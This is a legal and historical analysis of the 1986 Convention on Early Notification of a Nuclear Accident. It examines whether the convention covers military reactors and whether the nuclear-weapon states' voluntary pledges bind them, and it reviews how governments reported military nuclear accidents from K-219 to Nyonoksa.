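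The rest of the list supports this reading. For radioisotopes on the ground, the drafters limited the treaty to farming, industry, medicine and related research, but they put no such restriction by purpose on reactors, fuel-cycle plants or waste facilities. The words "wherever located" are weaker evidence, because in 1986 they fit the Soviet Union's civilian nuclear icebreakers as well as submarines.

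The record of 15 August supports the same reading. The American and Swiss experts said that the draft covered military facilities. Austria's expert said that it expressly included all military nuclear facilities and activities except weapons and weapons tests, though "expressly" is an exaggeration, since the text does not contain the word "military". India's expert complained that it was not enough to cover only "peaceful or non-peaceful reactors and fuel cycle facilities". These experts disagreed about whether the treaty went far enough, but they all described it as covering military facilities.

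The IAEA's legal adviser, Larry Johnson, later took this view too. In a 1998 IAEA Bulletin article, he and Franz-Nikolaus Flakus, a safety official, wrote that the "only exception" to the duty to notify was an accident connected with nuclear weapons or weapons tests. The same article described the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety as applying to land-based civil power plants, so they were aware of the distinction between civil and military facilities. A legal adviser cannot bind the parties, but Johnson's job was to know what the notification treaty covered.

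The treaty's preamble and the IAEA's peaceful mandate are weak grounds for reading "any nuclear reactor" as "any civilian nuclear reactor". The preamble refers to co-operation in "the safe development and use of nuclear energy", a phrase that in IAEA documents usually concerns peaceful uses. But it also refers to nuclear accidents without qualification, and such general language is a poor reason to narrow the treaty's scope. Because the agency's Statute gives it a peaceful mandate, one might also presume that governments don't bring their armed forces under a treaty adopted there without saying so. However, that mandate binds only the agency, while the duty to report falls on governments.

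Some of the statements that governments made on joining give the narrower reading better support. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* reproduces them. When Britain ratified in 1990, it affirmed that it would in practice report accidents involving military equipment or facilities which, "although not of the type specified in Article 1", had the consequences that Article 1 describes. This could equally mean that all military facilities fall outside Article 1 or that only those not on its list do. The plant at Burghfield, where Britain assembles its warheads, is not on the list because it is neither a reactor nor a fuel-cycle plant.

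India's 1988 declaration is harder to reconcile with the broad reading. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and Convention on Assistance* (1997), a circular that collects the parties' declarations, records India's complaint that the treaty should have covered accidents in any facility, vessel, aircraft or spacecraft "used for peaceful or military purposes as well as nuclear weapons". The complaint implies that the treaty did not cover all military vessels, although India's own expert had said in Vienna that it covered non-peaceful reactors. Saudi Arabia similarly declared in 1989 that states should report all accidents, civil or military. Both governments were protesting gaps in the treaty, so they had little reason to describe its coverage generously. Mauritius was more exact in 1992, when it regretted only the omission of military activities "which involve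 nuclear weapons".

American ratification adds little evidence for either side. When President Reagan (1987) sent the treaty to the Senate, his covering letter described it as a convention on accidents with significant transboundary effects and mentioned neither military reactors nor the treaty's omission of weapons. The letter was only three paragraphs long, so its failure to mention a new duty for the navy is weak evidence that the treaty created none. The United States could also have declared on ratification that it understood Article 1 to cover only civilian facilities, but the only declaration the Dutch Treaty Database records for it concerns the settlement of disputes.

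There are few examples of governments applying the treaty. According to the IAEA Bulletin, none had formally invoked it by 1998. But in 1988, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 1900 threatened to fall to earth, the Soviet Union told the IAEA that it would invoke the treaty if needed. The satellite carried a reactor and tracked ships for the Soviet navy, so a nuclear-weapon state was prepared to apply the treaty to a military reactor. However, other countries could track the satellite themselves, which they cannot do with a submarine.

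The broad reading is much stronger. The treaty's wording, the negotiators' descriptions and the view of the IAEA's lawyers all support it, while the narrower reading relies on a phrase in the preamble and a few ambiguous declarations. A more accurate summary is that the treaty covers civilian and military nuclear facilities but leaves out nuclear weapons.

### Applying the text to particular cases

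The table below uses the broad reading and, for every case except the weapons test, assumes an accidental release that could significantly affect another state. On the narrower reading, every mandatory entry would become voluntary.

| Case | Notice | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine reactor | Mandatory | "any nuclear reactor wherever located" |
| Plutonium production reactor | Mandatory | "any nuclear reactor" |
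| Military reprocessing plant | Mandatory | "any nuclear fuel cycle facility" |
| Defence waste store | Mandatory | "any radioactive waste management facility" |
| Factory making plutonium parts for warheads | Disputed | "nuclear fuel cycle", which the treaty does not define |
| Warhead fire | Voluntary | No item on the list fits; Article 3 |
| Weapons test | Voluntary | No item on the list fits, and a planned test is not an "accident" |
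| Reactor-powered missile | Disputed | "any nuclear reactor", against the omission of weapons |

Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. Reprocessing is a standard stage of the fuel cycle, and the American expert had described fuel-cycle facilities as covered irrespective of their use. A government would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that a plant reprocessing fuel for bombs isn't part of a *fuel* cycle because nobody will burn the plutonium as fuel. The argument also would not exempt the plant's waste, which has its own item on the list. The tank that exploded at Mayak in 1957 held this kind of waste.

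The argument is stronger for a factory that shapes plutonium metal into warhead cores. Its product will never be fuel, and the work is closer to making weapons than to anything in the civilian industry. But such a factory also produces and stores radioactive waste, so a fire that spread from the production line to the waste store might bring the accident back within Article 1.

The adopted text does not require notice of a release from a warhead, because the plutonium in it is not fuel and the radioisotope item covers only a short list of civilian purposes. On a submarine that carries nuclear missiles, the government must report a leak from the reactor, but notice is voluntary if a fire breaks open a warhead and leaves the reactor intact, even though people on the nearest coast would need a warning in both cases.

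A missile propelled by a reactor is both a reactor and a weapon. Taken literally, Article 1 covers its engine, but the United States had agreed to the text on the understanding that mandatory notice did not extend to weapons. No expert mentioned such a missile on the last afternoon. An accident to the engine should probably be treated as a reactor accident, because the drafters listed reactors without regard to what they were attached to. The missile's owner could still avoid the duty to notify if the engine's heat came from decaying radioisotopes instead of a chain reaction. The device would then not be a reactor, and the treaty covers radioisotope power sources only in space. Other governments might not be able to tell the difference from the first traces of a release.

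### Why no court is likely to settle the question

Under Article 11, the parties to such a dispute must first consult. If they have not settled it within a year, any of them may take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. If they cannot agree within six months on how to organise an arbitration, a party may ask the president of the court or the UN Secretary-General to appoint the arbitrators. This process is far too slow to obtain a warning during an accident, but a ruling could establish for future accidents whether Article 1 covers naval reactors.

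The same article lets a state declare, when it signs or joins, that it does not accept one or both of these binding procedures. According to the United Nations Treaty Series, the United States, the Soviet Union, China and France did so when they signed, and India, Israel and Pakistan did so when they joined. Britain is the only nuclear-armed party without such a declaration. North Korea also made one when it signed the treaty in 1986, but it has not ratified the treaty.

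About three dozen parties have opted out of Article 11's procedures for taking disputes to a tribunal, including Bolivia, Monaco and, most recently, Uzbekistan in 2025. Few are likely to have had submarines in mind. The Soviet declaration, for example, stated a general policy that international disputes should go to a court only if all sides agree. But seven of the eight nuclear-armed parties have opted out, and whatever their motives, no other party can use Article 11 to force them to defend their interpretation of the convention before a tribunal. A state that has opted out also cannot use the procedures against others. Britain has not opted out, so Ireland or Norway could bring a case against it over a submarine accident off Scotland, but France, which has opted out, could not.

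### Australia's planned naval reactors

Australia may become the first party without nuclear weapons that has to apply Article 1 to its own navy. Under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with Britain and the United States, it plans to buy American nuclear-powered submarines in the 2030s and later build others to a British design. In 2024 its parliament passed a law creating a separate safety regulator for the programme. The treaty requires the Australian government to warn other countries, and a domestic law cannot remove that duty.

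Australia would find it awkward to argue that these reactors are outside the treaty. Its expert told the final meeting in 1986 that states were accepting legal obligations for both civil and military facilities, and that a text with less would have been "indefensible". The expert also wanted governments to interpret the vague terms in Article 1 liberally. This was an easy position for a country with no naval reactors, but Australia ratified the treaty the next year, and the Dutch Treaty Database lists no Australian declaration on its scope or on disputes. A neighbour that has not opted out of dispute settlement either, such as New Zealand, could therefore take Australia to arbitration or to the court, but Indonesia could not, because it has opted out. Brazil, which is also building a nuclear-powered submarine, is in the same legal position as Australia.

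In practice, the transboundary condition would limit the duty more than any argument about military reactors. The main submarine base is near Perth, more than 2,000 kilometres from the nearest foreign country of any size, so a release there might well not be significant abroad. A release from a submarine in the narrow straits of South-East Asia would be more likely to meet the condition.

Australia will also host American and British submarines, which are due to rotate through the base near Perth from 2027 and remain American and British facilities under Article 1. If an American reactor leaked at the base and the release stayed within Australia, the United States would have to notify Australia only if the release still counted as transboundary. Australia would then benefit from the liberal reading of "transboundary" that its expert asked for in 1986.

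## The promises of the five nuclear-weapon states

Article 3 makes notice of weapons accidents voluntary, but each of the five nuclear-weapon states publicly promised to give it anyway. These unilateral pledges are outside the text of the treaty, and it is doubtful whether any of them is legally binding. They also differ in what they cover, although other governments later referred to them as if they were all the same.

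### What each government promised

All five governments spoke on 24 September 1986, the first day of the special session. The IAEA records paraphrase the speeches, some of them in translation, so small differences in wording, such as "would" and "was prepared to", are weak evidence of differences between the promises. Differences in what the promises covered matter more. Experts from most of these governments had already described their governments' intentions on 15 August, and the ministers were generally vaguer about weapons than the experts had been.

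The Soviet expert had been the most explicit at the August meeting. According to the IAEA record, the Soviet Union was prepared to inform other states about accidents "involving nuclear weapons or nuclear explosions" if the cross-border effects might be significant. In September Boris Shcherbina, the deputy prime minister who had led the emergency response at Chernobyl, said the Soviet Union was prepared to give notice of "all nuclear accidents" that threatened a transboundary release. His pledge, half a sentence in a list of Soviet proposals on nuclear safety, did not mention weapons or explosions, but on an ordinary reading "all" includes accidents with warheads.

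Britain's expert had said in August that her government intended to give notice of accidents with nuclear weapons, and would say so more formally at the special session. There, Peter Walker, the energy secretary, promised only to inform the IAEA and the states liable to be affected of an accident at Britain's "military installations", which would not include a lorry carrying warheads along a motorway. Britain's 1990 declaration, in the Dutch Treaty Database, covers "military facilities or equipment", which would include the lorry. The declaration presents this wider wording as what Walker had said.

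The American energy secretary, John Herrington, promised voluntary notice of "any other nuclear accident" that had or might have radiological effects across a border. His threshold was lower on paper than the one in Article 1 because he did not require the effects to be significant. For accidents that Article 1 does cover, he promised to notify the IAEA and the affected states and give them all available information, even before the United States ratified the convention. He did not repeat those commitments for the other accidents. Herrington had begun by reading a message from President Reagan, which praised the new treaties but contained no pledge.

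China seems to have decided late. According to a record from the office of the British Secretary of State for Energy, the Chinese minister Jiang Xinxiong favoured voluntary notification of military accidents at a meeting before the special session, but would not say whether China would make a declaration. Jiang made one at the session, covering accidents outside Article 1 that might have transboundary radiological effects. The Resident Representative of China to the IAEA (1986) confirmed on 24 November, in a note to the agency's director general, that China "will notify on a voluntary basis". Unlike the speeches, the note is the government's own written wording. It doesn't mention weapons, though China's expert had mentioned them in August.

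France had supported a treaty covering every kind of accident, but its own pledge was the weakest of the five. Its industry minister, Alain Madelin, told the IAEA conference that France planned to provide "appropriate information" on accidents outside Article 1 that were likely to have significant effects across a border. "Likely" is a higher threshold than the "might" in the American and Chinese pledges. Madelin also made the promise subject to the conditions that the French expert had set out on 15 August, including the right to withhold information that could endanger national security.

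| Government | Weapons accidents named | Tests named | Threshold of harm | Who is to be told | Reserved discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | In August only | "Nuclear explosions", in August only | Danger of a transboundary release; in August, significant effects | Other states, in August only | None stated |
| Britain | In August; "equipment" in 1990 | No | None stated in 1986; Article 1 consequences in 1990 | IAEA and affected states | None stated, but "in practice" in 1990 |
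| United States | No, but "any other nuclear accident" | No | Actual or possible transboundary radiological effects | Not stated | "Voluntarily" |
| China | In August only | No | Possible transboundary radiological effects | Not stated | "On a voluntary basis" |
| France | No | No | Likely and significant transboundary effects | Not stated | "Appropriate" information; national security |

Some governments thought the five states had promised more than they had. Austria's and Finland's experts both took the August statements to include weapons tests, although only the Soviet expert had mentioned explosions. His offer was limited to accidents, so it might have covered an accidental release of radioactive gas from a test, but not the test itself. It also required little of Moscow at the time, because the Soviet Union had suspended its testing.

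None of the five pledges sets a deadline or lists what a notice must contain. The lack of a deadline is a serious weakness in a promise of early warning. For accidents under Article 1, the treaty requires notice "forthwith". A government could report a warhead fire a month after it happened, in a single sentence, and still claim to have kept its pledge.

### Whether the pledges bind

A state can bind itself by a promise that no other state has signed. In the leading case, Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice in 1973 to stop French nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the Pacific. France refused to take part, but during 1974 its president and ministers announced several times, including at press conferences and before the UN General Assembly, that the tests would move underground once that summer's series was over. In its *Nuclear Tests* judgments (1974), the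 Court held by nine votes to six that these statements bound France and that no dispute therefore remained.

The judges reasoned that a public statement is binding if the state making it intends to be bound. No other state has to accept it or offer anything in return. But a statement that limits a state's freedom of action must be read narrowly.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew on this judgment and later ones for its *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006). Lawyers commonly use these principles as a statement of the law, though they are not a treaty. A declaration binds a state if it is public, shows a will to be bound, and is clear and specific. The speaker must also have the authority to commit the state. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers have this authority automatically, and other ministers may have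 it within their own field. What a declaration commits a state to depends on its content, the circumstances in which it was made and the reactions of other governments.

All five pledges meet the test of publicity, since ministers made them at a plenary meeting of the IAEA's member states. The speakers probably also had the authority to make them. None was a foreign minister, but each spoke for his government at a conference called to adopt the treaty, and Shcherbina, Jiang and Herrington also signed it. Herrington's department built America's warheads, so accidents involving them were within his field.

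The pledges vary more in clarity:

- Britain's 1990 declaration is the clearest, because it identifies the equipment, the threshold and the recipients. Walker's speech is clear only about installations, and a restrictive reading would leave out weapons in transit.
- The American and Chinese pledges are reasonably clear about which accidents they cover. They don't name weapons, but Article 3 was written mainly to deal with weapons, so even a restrictive reading should include them.
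- The Soviet pledge has a clear scope, but "was prepared to notify" could express a readiness to act without a commitment to do so.
- The French pledge probably fails. A government that promises "appropriate" information, and may withhold whatever endangers its security, has left itself free to send nothing.

Intention is the hardest test for all of the promises to meet. A government makes every unilateral promise voluntarily and can still be bound by it afterwards, so the word "voluntary" does not settle whether a state intended to be bound. But China's phrase "on a voluntary basis" more naturally means that each notice will be a free choice. The American expert had called notification a matter of "national policy", and Herrington added that the treaty would require no change in that policy. Governments usually keep the right to change their policies. The United States had also spent four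 weeks refusing a legal duty to report weapons accidents, so it probably did not mean to accept one in a speech the following month.

The governments that wanted the pledges mostly asked for political commitments. At the August meeting, Switzerland's expert asked for "a political declaration", Iraq's asked for a firm political commitment from ministers, and Belgium's asked for a declaration of intent. Ireland's expert regretted that not all five governments had been able to make such notice mandatory. Iraq's expert claimed that some nuclear-weapon states intended to treat such notice as an obligation, but the published statements from that afternoon don't support this.

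The form of the pledges supports the same conclusion. Only Britain included its pledge in a declaration attached to the treaty. China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States attached declarations on disputes when they signed, but the United Nations Treaty Series shows that none of them included their pledges. They didn't add them on ratification either.

A second judgment, *Frontier Dispute (Burkina Faso/Mali)*, which the International Court of Justice decided three months after the 1986 special session, strengthens this objection. Mali's president had made a remark to a news agency about accepting the findings of a mediation commission, and the court held that it did not bind Mali. The court reasoned that France in 1974 had been addressing the whole world and could do so only through unilateral statements, whereas Mali and Burkina Faso could have made an agreement. The five governments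 were themselves negotiating an agreement in 1986, and the United States at least had insisted on keeping weapons out of the agreement's mandatory part.

The best argument that the pledges are binding is that other states relied on them. Spain's and Indonesia's experts had cited the assurances when they joined the consensus in August. India wrote in 1988 that it was ratifying "in view of the solemn assurances" of the five, and that it gave public declarations of state policy the same validity as other international commitments. The Dutch Treaty Database lists no objection to India's statement from any of the five. However, India also wrote that the five had undertaken to notify "all accidents". Most of them had promised less than that, and India's statement could not expand their promises.

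The pledges are probably political commitments. Britain's 1990 declaration has the best claim to be legally binding, since it accompanied the ratification and officials presumably chose the words with care. But the words they chose, "would in practice notify", describe what Britain expects to do without saying that it must. A court might still find a pledge binding, because the French ministers in 1974 had not spoken of a legal obligation either. The government concerned could then not revoke its pledge arbitrarily. Under the Guiding Principles, whether a revocation is arbitrary depends partly on how far others have relied on the pledge, and India's declaration would be useful evidence of such reliance.

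A court is unlikely to rule on these pledges. The treaty's dispute procedures cover only its interpretation and application, and the pledges are not part of the treaty. Britain is the only one of the five states that accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and since 2017 it has excluded disputes connected with nuclear weapons unless the other four also consent and take part.

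### Egypt's declaration

Egypt tried to connect the pledges to the treaty. When it ratified the treaty in July 1988, it declared that it views Articles 1 and 2 "in the light of the official declarations" by the five governments. Sri Lanka made a nearly identical declaration in 1991, but mentioned only Article 1. In Vienna, Egypt's expert had wanted a treaty that covered all nuclear accidents and had accepted Article 3 as a compromise. The declaration seems to record why Egypt found the narrower scope acceptable.

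Egypt's statement cannot add weapons to the list in Article 1. Lawyers call a statement of this kind an interpretative declaration, which sets out how one party understands the text but does not change anyone's obligations. Egypt could argue that the pledges themselves help to interpret the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty's context includes an instrument that one or more parties made in connection with its conclusion, if the other parties accept it as related to the treaty. The five ministers spoke two days before the conference adopted the text, and many governments had asked them to, but it is less clear that a speech counts as an instrument. Even if it does, context only helps a reader choose between meanings the words allow, so the pledges could not add warheads to the list or change "may notify" to "shall notify".

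Egypt's wording also makes the five pledges look more alike than they are. Egypt said all five governments were ready to notify the IAEA and any affected state of any accident outside Article 1 that might have cross-border consequences, but only Britain had named those recipients for such accidents. Egypt also left out France's exception for national security. It said the five would notify "on a voluntary basis". India's reference to solemn assurances supports the case that the pledges are binding, but Egypt's description weakens it, because Egypt stood to benefit from the pledges and still called notification voluntary.

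The declaration is useful mainly as evidence that Egypt relied on the pledges, because it did not make Egypt's consent conditional on them. If one of the five states withdrew its pledge, Egypt could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would then also lose its right to warnings about reactor accidents.

### Russia and the other nuclear-armed states

Russia presents itself as the continuation of the Soviet Union under another name, and most governments accept this. So if the 1986 pledge bound the Soviet Union, it should bind Russia too. In January 1992 the Russian foreign ministry told other governments that Russia would keep meeting the obligations in Soviet international agreements. These clearly include the Early Notification Convention, and the Dutch Treaty Database lists the Soviet dates of signature and ratification as Russia's. But the ministry's statement may not cover the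 pledge, which was unilateral and so not an agreement. The only declaration the database lists for Russia is the Soviet one on disputes. It is unclear whether any Russian government has expressly adopted the pledge on other accidents.

The database lists no similar pledge by India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. India's position is the most awkward because it complained that the treaty left out weapons accidents, then tested weapons and declared itself a nuclear power ten years later. Its entry still contains only the old complaint. A 2007 agreement requires India and Pakistan to tell each other about certain accidents with nuclear weapons, but not to tell other countries downwind.

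Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and a promise to report accidents with them would come close to confirming that it does. South Africa made no pledge either. It was in a similar position when it joined in August 1987, because it was secretly building nuclear bombs, which it later dismantled.

North Korea signed the treaty but never ratified it. In 1986, twenty years before its first nuclear test, it declared that it would apply the treaty provisionally because nuclear safety was urgent. According to an IAEA note in the United Nations Treaty Series, such a declaration means only that the state applies the treaty in practice, without bringing it into force. In any case, provisional application would not have required North Korea to report an accident with a warhead.

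## Military nuclear accidents since 1986 and who was told

A government that says nothing after a military nuclear accident has not necessarily broken a commitment. Article 1 requires it to give notice if the source is on the treaty's list, which includes reactors, and a significant release might reach another state. Its pledge covers accidents involving weapons and other sources outside the list if the effects might cross a border. Neither commitment requires notice if nothing is likely to cross a border.

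Most of the well-documented military nuclear accidents since 1986 are Soviet or Russian. This is partly because the Soviet Union and Russia have lost more submarines than anyone else in this period, and partly because Norway watches the Russian Northern Fleet closely and complains publicly when it is not told about an accident.

### K-219 and Komsomolets

On 3 October 1986, a week after the Soviet Union signed the convention, missile fuel leaked into a launch tube of the submarine K-219 and exploded. The submarine was several hundred miles from Bermuda and had two reactors and about 30 nuclear warheads aboard. The crew shut down the reactors by hand. A Soviet merchant ship took the submarine in tow, but the towline broke and the submarine sank on 6 October.

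Gorbachev sent Reagan a personal message. The National Security Archive (2016), which published the Politburo's discussion of the sinking, says Moscow informed Washington on the day of the explosion. But Reagan noted the call in his diary on 4 October and added, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect" (*Diary Entry*, 1986). The diary is probably the better evidence, which would make the delay about a day. The message reached the White House two hours before the Soviet news agency TASS reported the fire, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. The Soviet government had never before officially confirmed an accident of this kind.

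When the submarine sank, Gorbachev proposed informing the Americans, the IAEA and TASS "as we acted last time", as well as the leaders of the socialist countries, according to the National Security Archive's transcript, *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU*. The navy's commander, Admiral Chernavin, told the meeting that contamination from the wreck, which lies about 5,000 metres down, would seep out over a long period and would not reach the surface.

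The convention did not enter into force until 27 October, so only the Soviet pledge of 24 September could have applied. That pledge covered accidents that threatened a transboundary release, and Chernavin had advised that this one did not. Moscow therefore volunteered more than it had promised. It also had other reasons to speak. Gorbachev was due to meet Reagan in Iceland on 11 October, and a burning missile submarine on the surface of the western Atlantic could hardly have been hidden from the US Navy. In his message he gave assurances that no missile would launch by accident, the kind of fear that the 1971 hot-line agreement addressed. Although K-219 is a good example of prompt notice, it is weak evidence that the new promises caused that notice.

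The convention already bound both the Soviet Union and Norway when the submarine Komsomolets caught fire in the Norwegian Sea on 7 April 1989. The fire began at 11:41 a.m. and the submarine sank at about 5:15 p.m. Of the 69 men on board, 42 died, many of them in the freezing water. Randal (1989) reports in *Soviets Say 42 Killed Aboard Sub* that Gorbachev's message reached the Norwegian prime minister at about 5 a.m. the next day, some 18 hours after the fire began and more than an hour after the British government had received a similar one. The IAEA said that the Soviet Union had notified it early the same day.

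Part of the delay came from sending the notice through the Soviet leadership. The Los Angeles Times' *No Sub Radiation Peril, Soviets Say* (1989) cites Moscow sources who said that the Kremlin wanted to get the word out quickly, but that Gorbachev and his foreign minister were still on their way back from London. Article 7 of the convention tells each party to name a contact point that is available at all hours, so that a warning need not wait for a head of government to return. Norway already knew about the accident because its air force had spotted survivors on overloaded rafts, but it needed information about the reactor from Moscow.

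A Norwegian spokesman called the Soviet information "accurate but scant". The defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, said publicly that this type of submarine had two reactors, but Norway's radiation authority later established that it had one. *The Komsomolets Disaster* (Montgomery 1995), an article in a CIA journal, still gave the number as two six years after the sinking. Norway, the country nearest the wreck, was therefore estimating the danger from the wrong number of reactors, an error that one line in the Soviet message would have prevented.

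The Soviet government was eventually more open about the weapons. Officials at first refused to say whether the submarine carried any, but two days after it sank, TASS reported that two nuclear warheads were on board. The United States would normally have refused to confirm such a detail, but the Soviet Union disclosed it to reassure neighbouring countries.

Article 1 probably did not require any of this. The first air and water samples were normal. Small releases from the reactor compartment later turned up near the wreck, but seawater dilutes them quickly, and the wreck is 1,685 metres down and far from any coast. A serious release was easier to imagine while the fire was burning. Norway seems to have thought the post-Chernobyl agreements were relevant, since it followed them in sending its own measurements to the Soviet Union and several other countries. The Soviet Union did not formally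 invoke the convention.

This openness did not last the summer. In June 1989 an older Soviet submarine had an accident off Norway, and Oslo complained that Moscow had not informed it. Newspapers called it a fire, but later accounts describe a leak in the reactor's cooling circuit. In July the crew of a Norwegian ship saw smoke pouring from another nuclear submarine. The Los Angeles Times' *Fire Aboard Sub?* reported that a Soviet spokesman called it a military exercise. The foreign minister, Thorvald Stoltenberg, summoned the Soviet ambassador and said that a warning would have been useful "whether it was an exercise or not". The June accident is more troubling for the treaty because coolant from a damaged reactor is radioactive. It is not well established how much escaped or whether anyone in Moscow thought it might reach Norway.

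### Tomsk-7 and WIPP

Accidents on land are easier to assess because people can map the contamination. On 6 April 1993, a tank of uranium solution overheated and exploded at the reprocessing plant in Tomsk-7, a closed city in Siberia where the Soviet Union, and then Russia, made plutonium for weapons. The blast broke through the building and spread radioactive material over roughly a hundred square kilometres of mostly snow-covered forest, with one small village near the edge. Russia's nuclear ministry made the accident public and informed the IAEA within about a day, then let the agency's experts visit.

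A military reprocessing plant is on the treaty's list, but Russia probably had no duty to notify because the contamination stayed close to the plant and the nearest foreign country, Kazakhstan, was more than 500 kilometres away. Russia was still much more open than the Soviet Union had been about Kyshtym, which it kept quiet for decades.

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico is an underground store that by law takes only waste from American defence programmes. On 14 February 2014, a drum from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory burst there because workers had packed it with organic cat litter, which reacted with the nitrate salts in the waste. Small amounts of plutonium and americium got past the ventilation filters to the surface, and about twenty workers received slight internal doses. The Department of Energy announced a radiation alarm the next day, and measurements over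 the following week showed that traces had left the site.

A defence waste store is also on the list, but the release was far too small to matter at the Mexican border, roughly 250 kilometres away. There seems to be no record of a notice to Mexico or the IAEA under the convention, and none was required. The public heard quickly for domestic reasons. New Mexico's environment department could demand answers because it regulates the hazardous chemicals in the waste, and a university laboratory near the site was taking its own air samples.

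### Kursk and Tireless

The Kursk, a Russian submarine with two reactors, sank in the Barents Sea about 250 kilometres from Norway on the morning of 12 August 2000 after two explosions. All 118 men on board died. According to *The Kursk Accident* (Amundsen, Lind and colleagues, 2001), a report by Norway's radiation authority, the authority heard rumours of the accident from a rescue centre in northern Norway at 09:50 on 14 August. At 13:10 it passed them on to the other Nordic countries and the IAEA. At about 16:30 it received a fax from the Norwegian embassy in Moscow, reporting that Russian officials had confirmed the accident and said that the reactors were shut down and that there were no nuclear weapons on board.

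That was some 55 hours after the explosions, and only after Norway had asked. The country downwind had informed the IAEA about an accident in another country's navy, the reverse of the treaty's procedure. A review by the same authority, Statens strålevern's *Beredskapen ved havariet av den russisk reaktordrevne ubåten Kursk i Barentshavet* (2001), adds that neither the other Nordic governments nor the IAEA knew anything that Norway did not.

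However, the same review described the sinking of the Kursk as not a nuclear accident and reported no release of radioactivity. Divers and instruments found normal levels around and inside the wreck. Russia could therefore argue that it had owed no notice, and the Norwegian findings would support it. But because Russia said so little about the reactors, Norway's crisis committee had to assemble its own experts on 15 August to assess how dangerous the reactors might be, and it met almost every day for over a week. Much of that work would have been unnecessary if the first Russian message had arrived on 12 August with a few technical details.

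In May 2000, while the British submarine Tireless was in the Mediterranean, coolant leaked from a crack in its reactor's primary circuit, the pipework that carries water through the core. The crew shut the reactor down and the submarine went to Gibraltar, where it stayed for almost a year for repairs. British officials said that no radioactivity had escaped from the vessel. They told the Spanish government about the fault through diplomatic channels, and Spain's nuclear regulator later received technical briefings, but it is unclear how soon after the leak Britain first notified Spain. Many people living around the bay thought the early accounts understated the problem, and the European Commission later took Britain to court over what it had told the local population.

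The Tireless was docked within a few kilometres of Spanish towns, so any sizeable release there would almost certainly have met the convention's test of significance. The question was whether a release was "likely", and with the reactor shut down, Britain could reasonably say that it was not. Some critics worried as much about the repair as about the original leak, but the convention has no rule about announcing risky repairs.

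### Norway's agreement with Russia

In addition to the convention, Norway had a notification agreement with Russia, signed in 1993, and after the Kursk sank the two prime ministers signed a memorandum committing both countries to alert each other immediately to accidents at sea, according to MarineLink's *Russia And Norway To Join Forces During Disasters At Sea* (2000).

The arrangement failed on 29 December 2011, when the missile submarine Yekaterinburg burned for about 20 hours in a dry dock near Murmansk, a little over 100 kilometres from the Norwegian border. The submarine had two reactors, and the Barents Observer's *No deal on nuclear accident warning* reported that it also had nuclear warheads on board. Bellona (2015), a Norwegian environmental group that follows the Northern Fleet, thought this likely. Norway's radiation authority learned of the fire from the media and got confusing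 answers when it asked Moscow about it.

Norwegian officials disagreed about how to describe the lapse. The governor of the border county said Russia had violated a regional obligation to warn, as NewsInEnglish.no (2012) reported, while a state secretary in the foreign ministry said more cautiously that Norway would have preferred a warning. Neither complaint was about the convention. The underlying problem was that Russia did not accept that the 1993 agreement clearly covered military installations, which make up most of the nuclear installations on the Kola Peninsula. In 2013 Oleg Kryukov, an official at Rosatom, the state corporation in charge of Russia's civilian nuclear power stations and icebreakers, said negotiators were trying to widen the wording to include defence ministry sites.

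New notification procedures between Norway and Russia followed in September 2015. Norway's foreign minister said they would ensure early notification, according to the government's *Agreement on notification of nuclear incidents between Norway and Russia*. Bellona's director, Nils Bøhmer, welcomed them on the condition that Russia would "actually inform Norway". Rosatom, whose director signed for Russia according to BarentsObserver, does not run the navy.

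The next serious accident came on 1 July 2019, when a fire on the Losharik, a secret nuclear-powered submarine built for deep-sea work, killed 14 sailors in Russian waters in the Barents Sea. The defence ministry told Putin the same day and the public nearly a day after the fire, according to The Moscow Times (2019). The defence minister said the fire had started in the battery compartment. Putin asked about the reactor and was told the crew had isolated it, according to DW's *Putin says sub nuclear reactor was isolated*.

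Accounts differ on what Russia told Norway. Al Arabiya's *Norway says Moscow told of 'gas explosion' on Russian sub* (2019) quotes Per Strand, the head of Norway's radiation authority, as telling reporters that the Russian authorities had confirmed a gas explosion and that he was still waiting to learn whether there was a reactor on board. The Russian defence ministry replied that it had never sent Norway any notification about the vessel, according to TASS's *Russian Defense Ministry denies notifying Norway about submersible fire*. Both statements could be true if a Russian civilian official answered a Norwegian question without the ministry's knowledge, but that is a guess.

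Nilsen (2022) wrote in *Russia Pauses Nuclear Safety Cooperation With Norway in the North* that Russia had never informed Norway about any accident involving military reactors. This fits the record since 1993 if it refers only to notices that Russia sent on its own initiative, but Norway's embassy did obtain confirmation in the Kursk case. Nobody has shown that Losharik released radioactive material, and if its reactor was safely isolated, Russia did not owe a notice under the convention. Russia may still have broken the bilateral arrangements if they covered the navy by then.

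### What Russia told the IAEA about Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion off the missile test site at Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five Rosatom employees. The defence ministry announced an explosion the same day (Krzyzaniak 2019). Two days later Rosatom said the accident had involved "isotopic power sources". According to Nilsen, Russia did not notify Norway. *Radioactive incident in Arkhangelsk in The Federation of Russia* (2019), the first announcement by the Norwegian Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority, could cite only Russian media reports that the cause was a test of a liquid-fuelled engine.

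The IAEA contacted Russia, whose reply is the most important piece of state practice on military accidents under the convention. As quoted in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019), the Ministry of Emergency Situations said the convention did not apply because the facility "does not belong to the facilities for the peaceful use of nuclear energy". It added that radiation in the region had returned to the natural background level.

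Russia's argument that the convention covers only peaceful uses is weak. Neither the treaty's wording nor its negotiating record supports it, and the Soviet Union was itself prepared to invoke the convention for Cosmos 1900, a naval satellite. Russia offered this reading to explain its own silence, and it doesn't change the treaty's meaning unless the other parties accept it. But it shows how Russia is likely to respond to the next accident.

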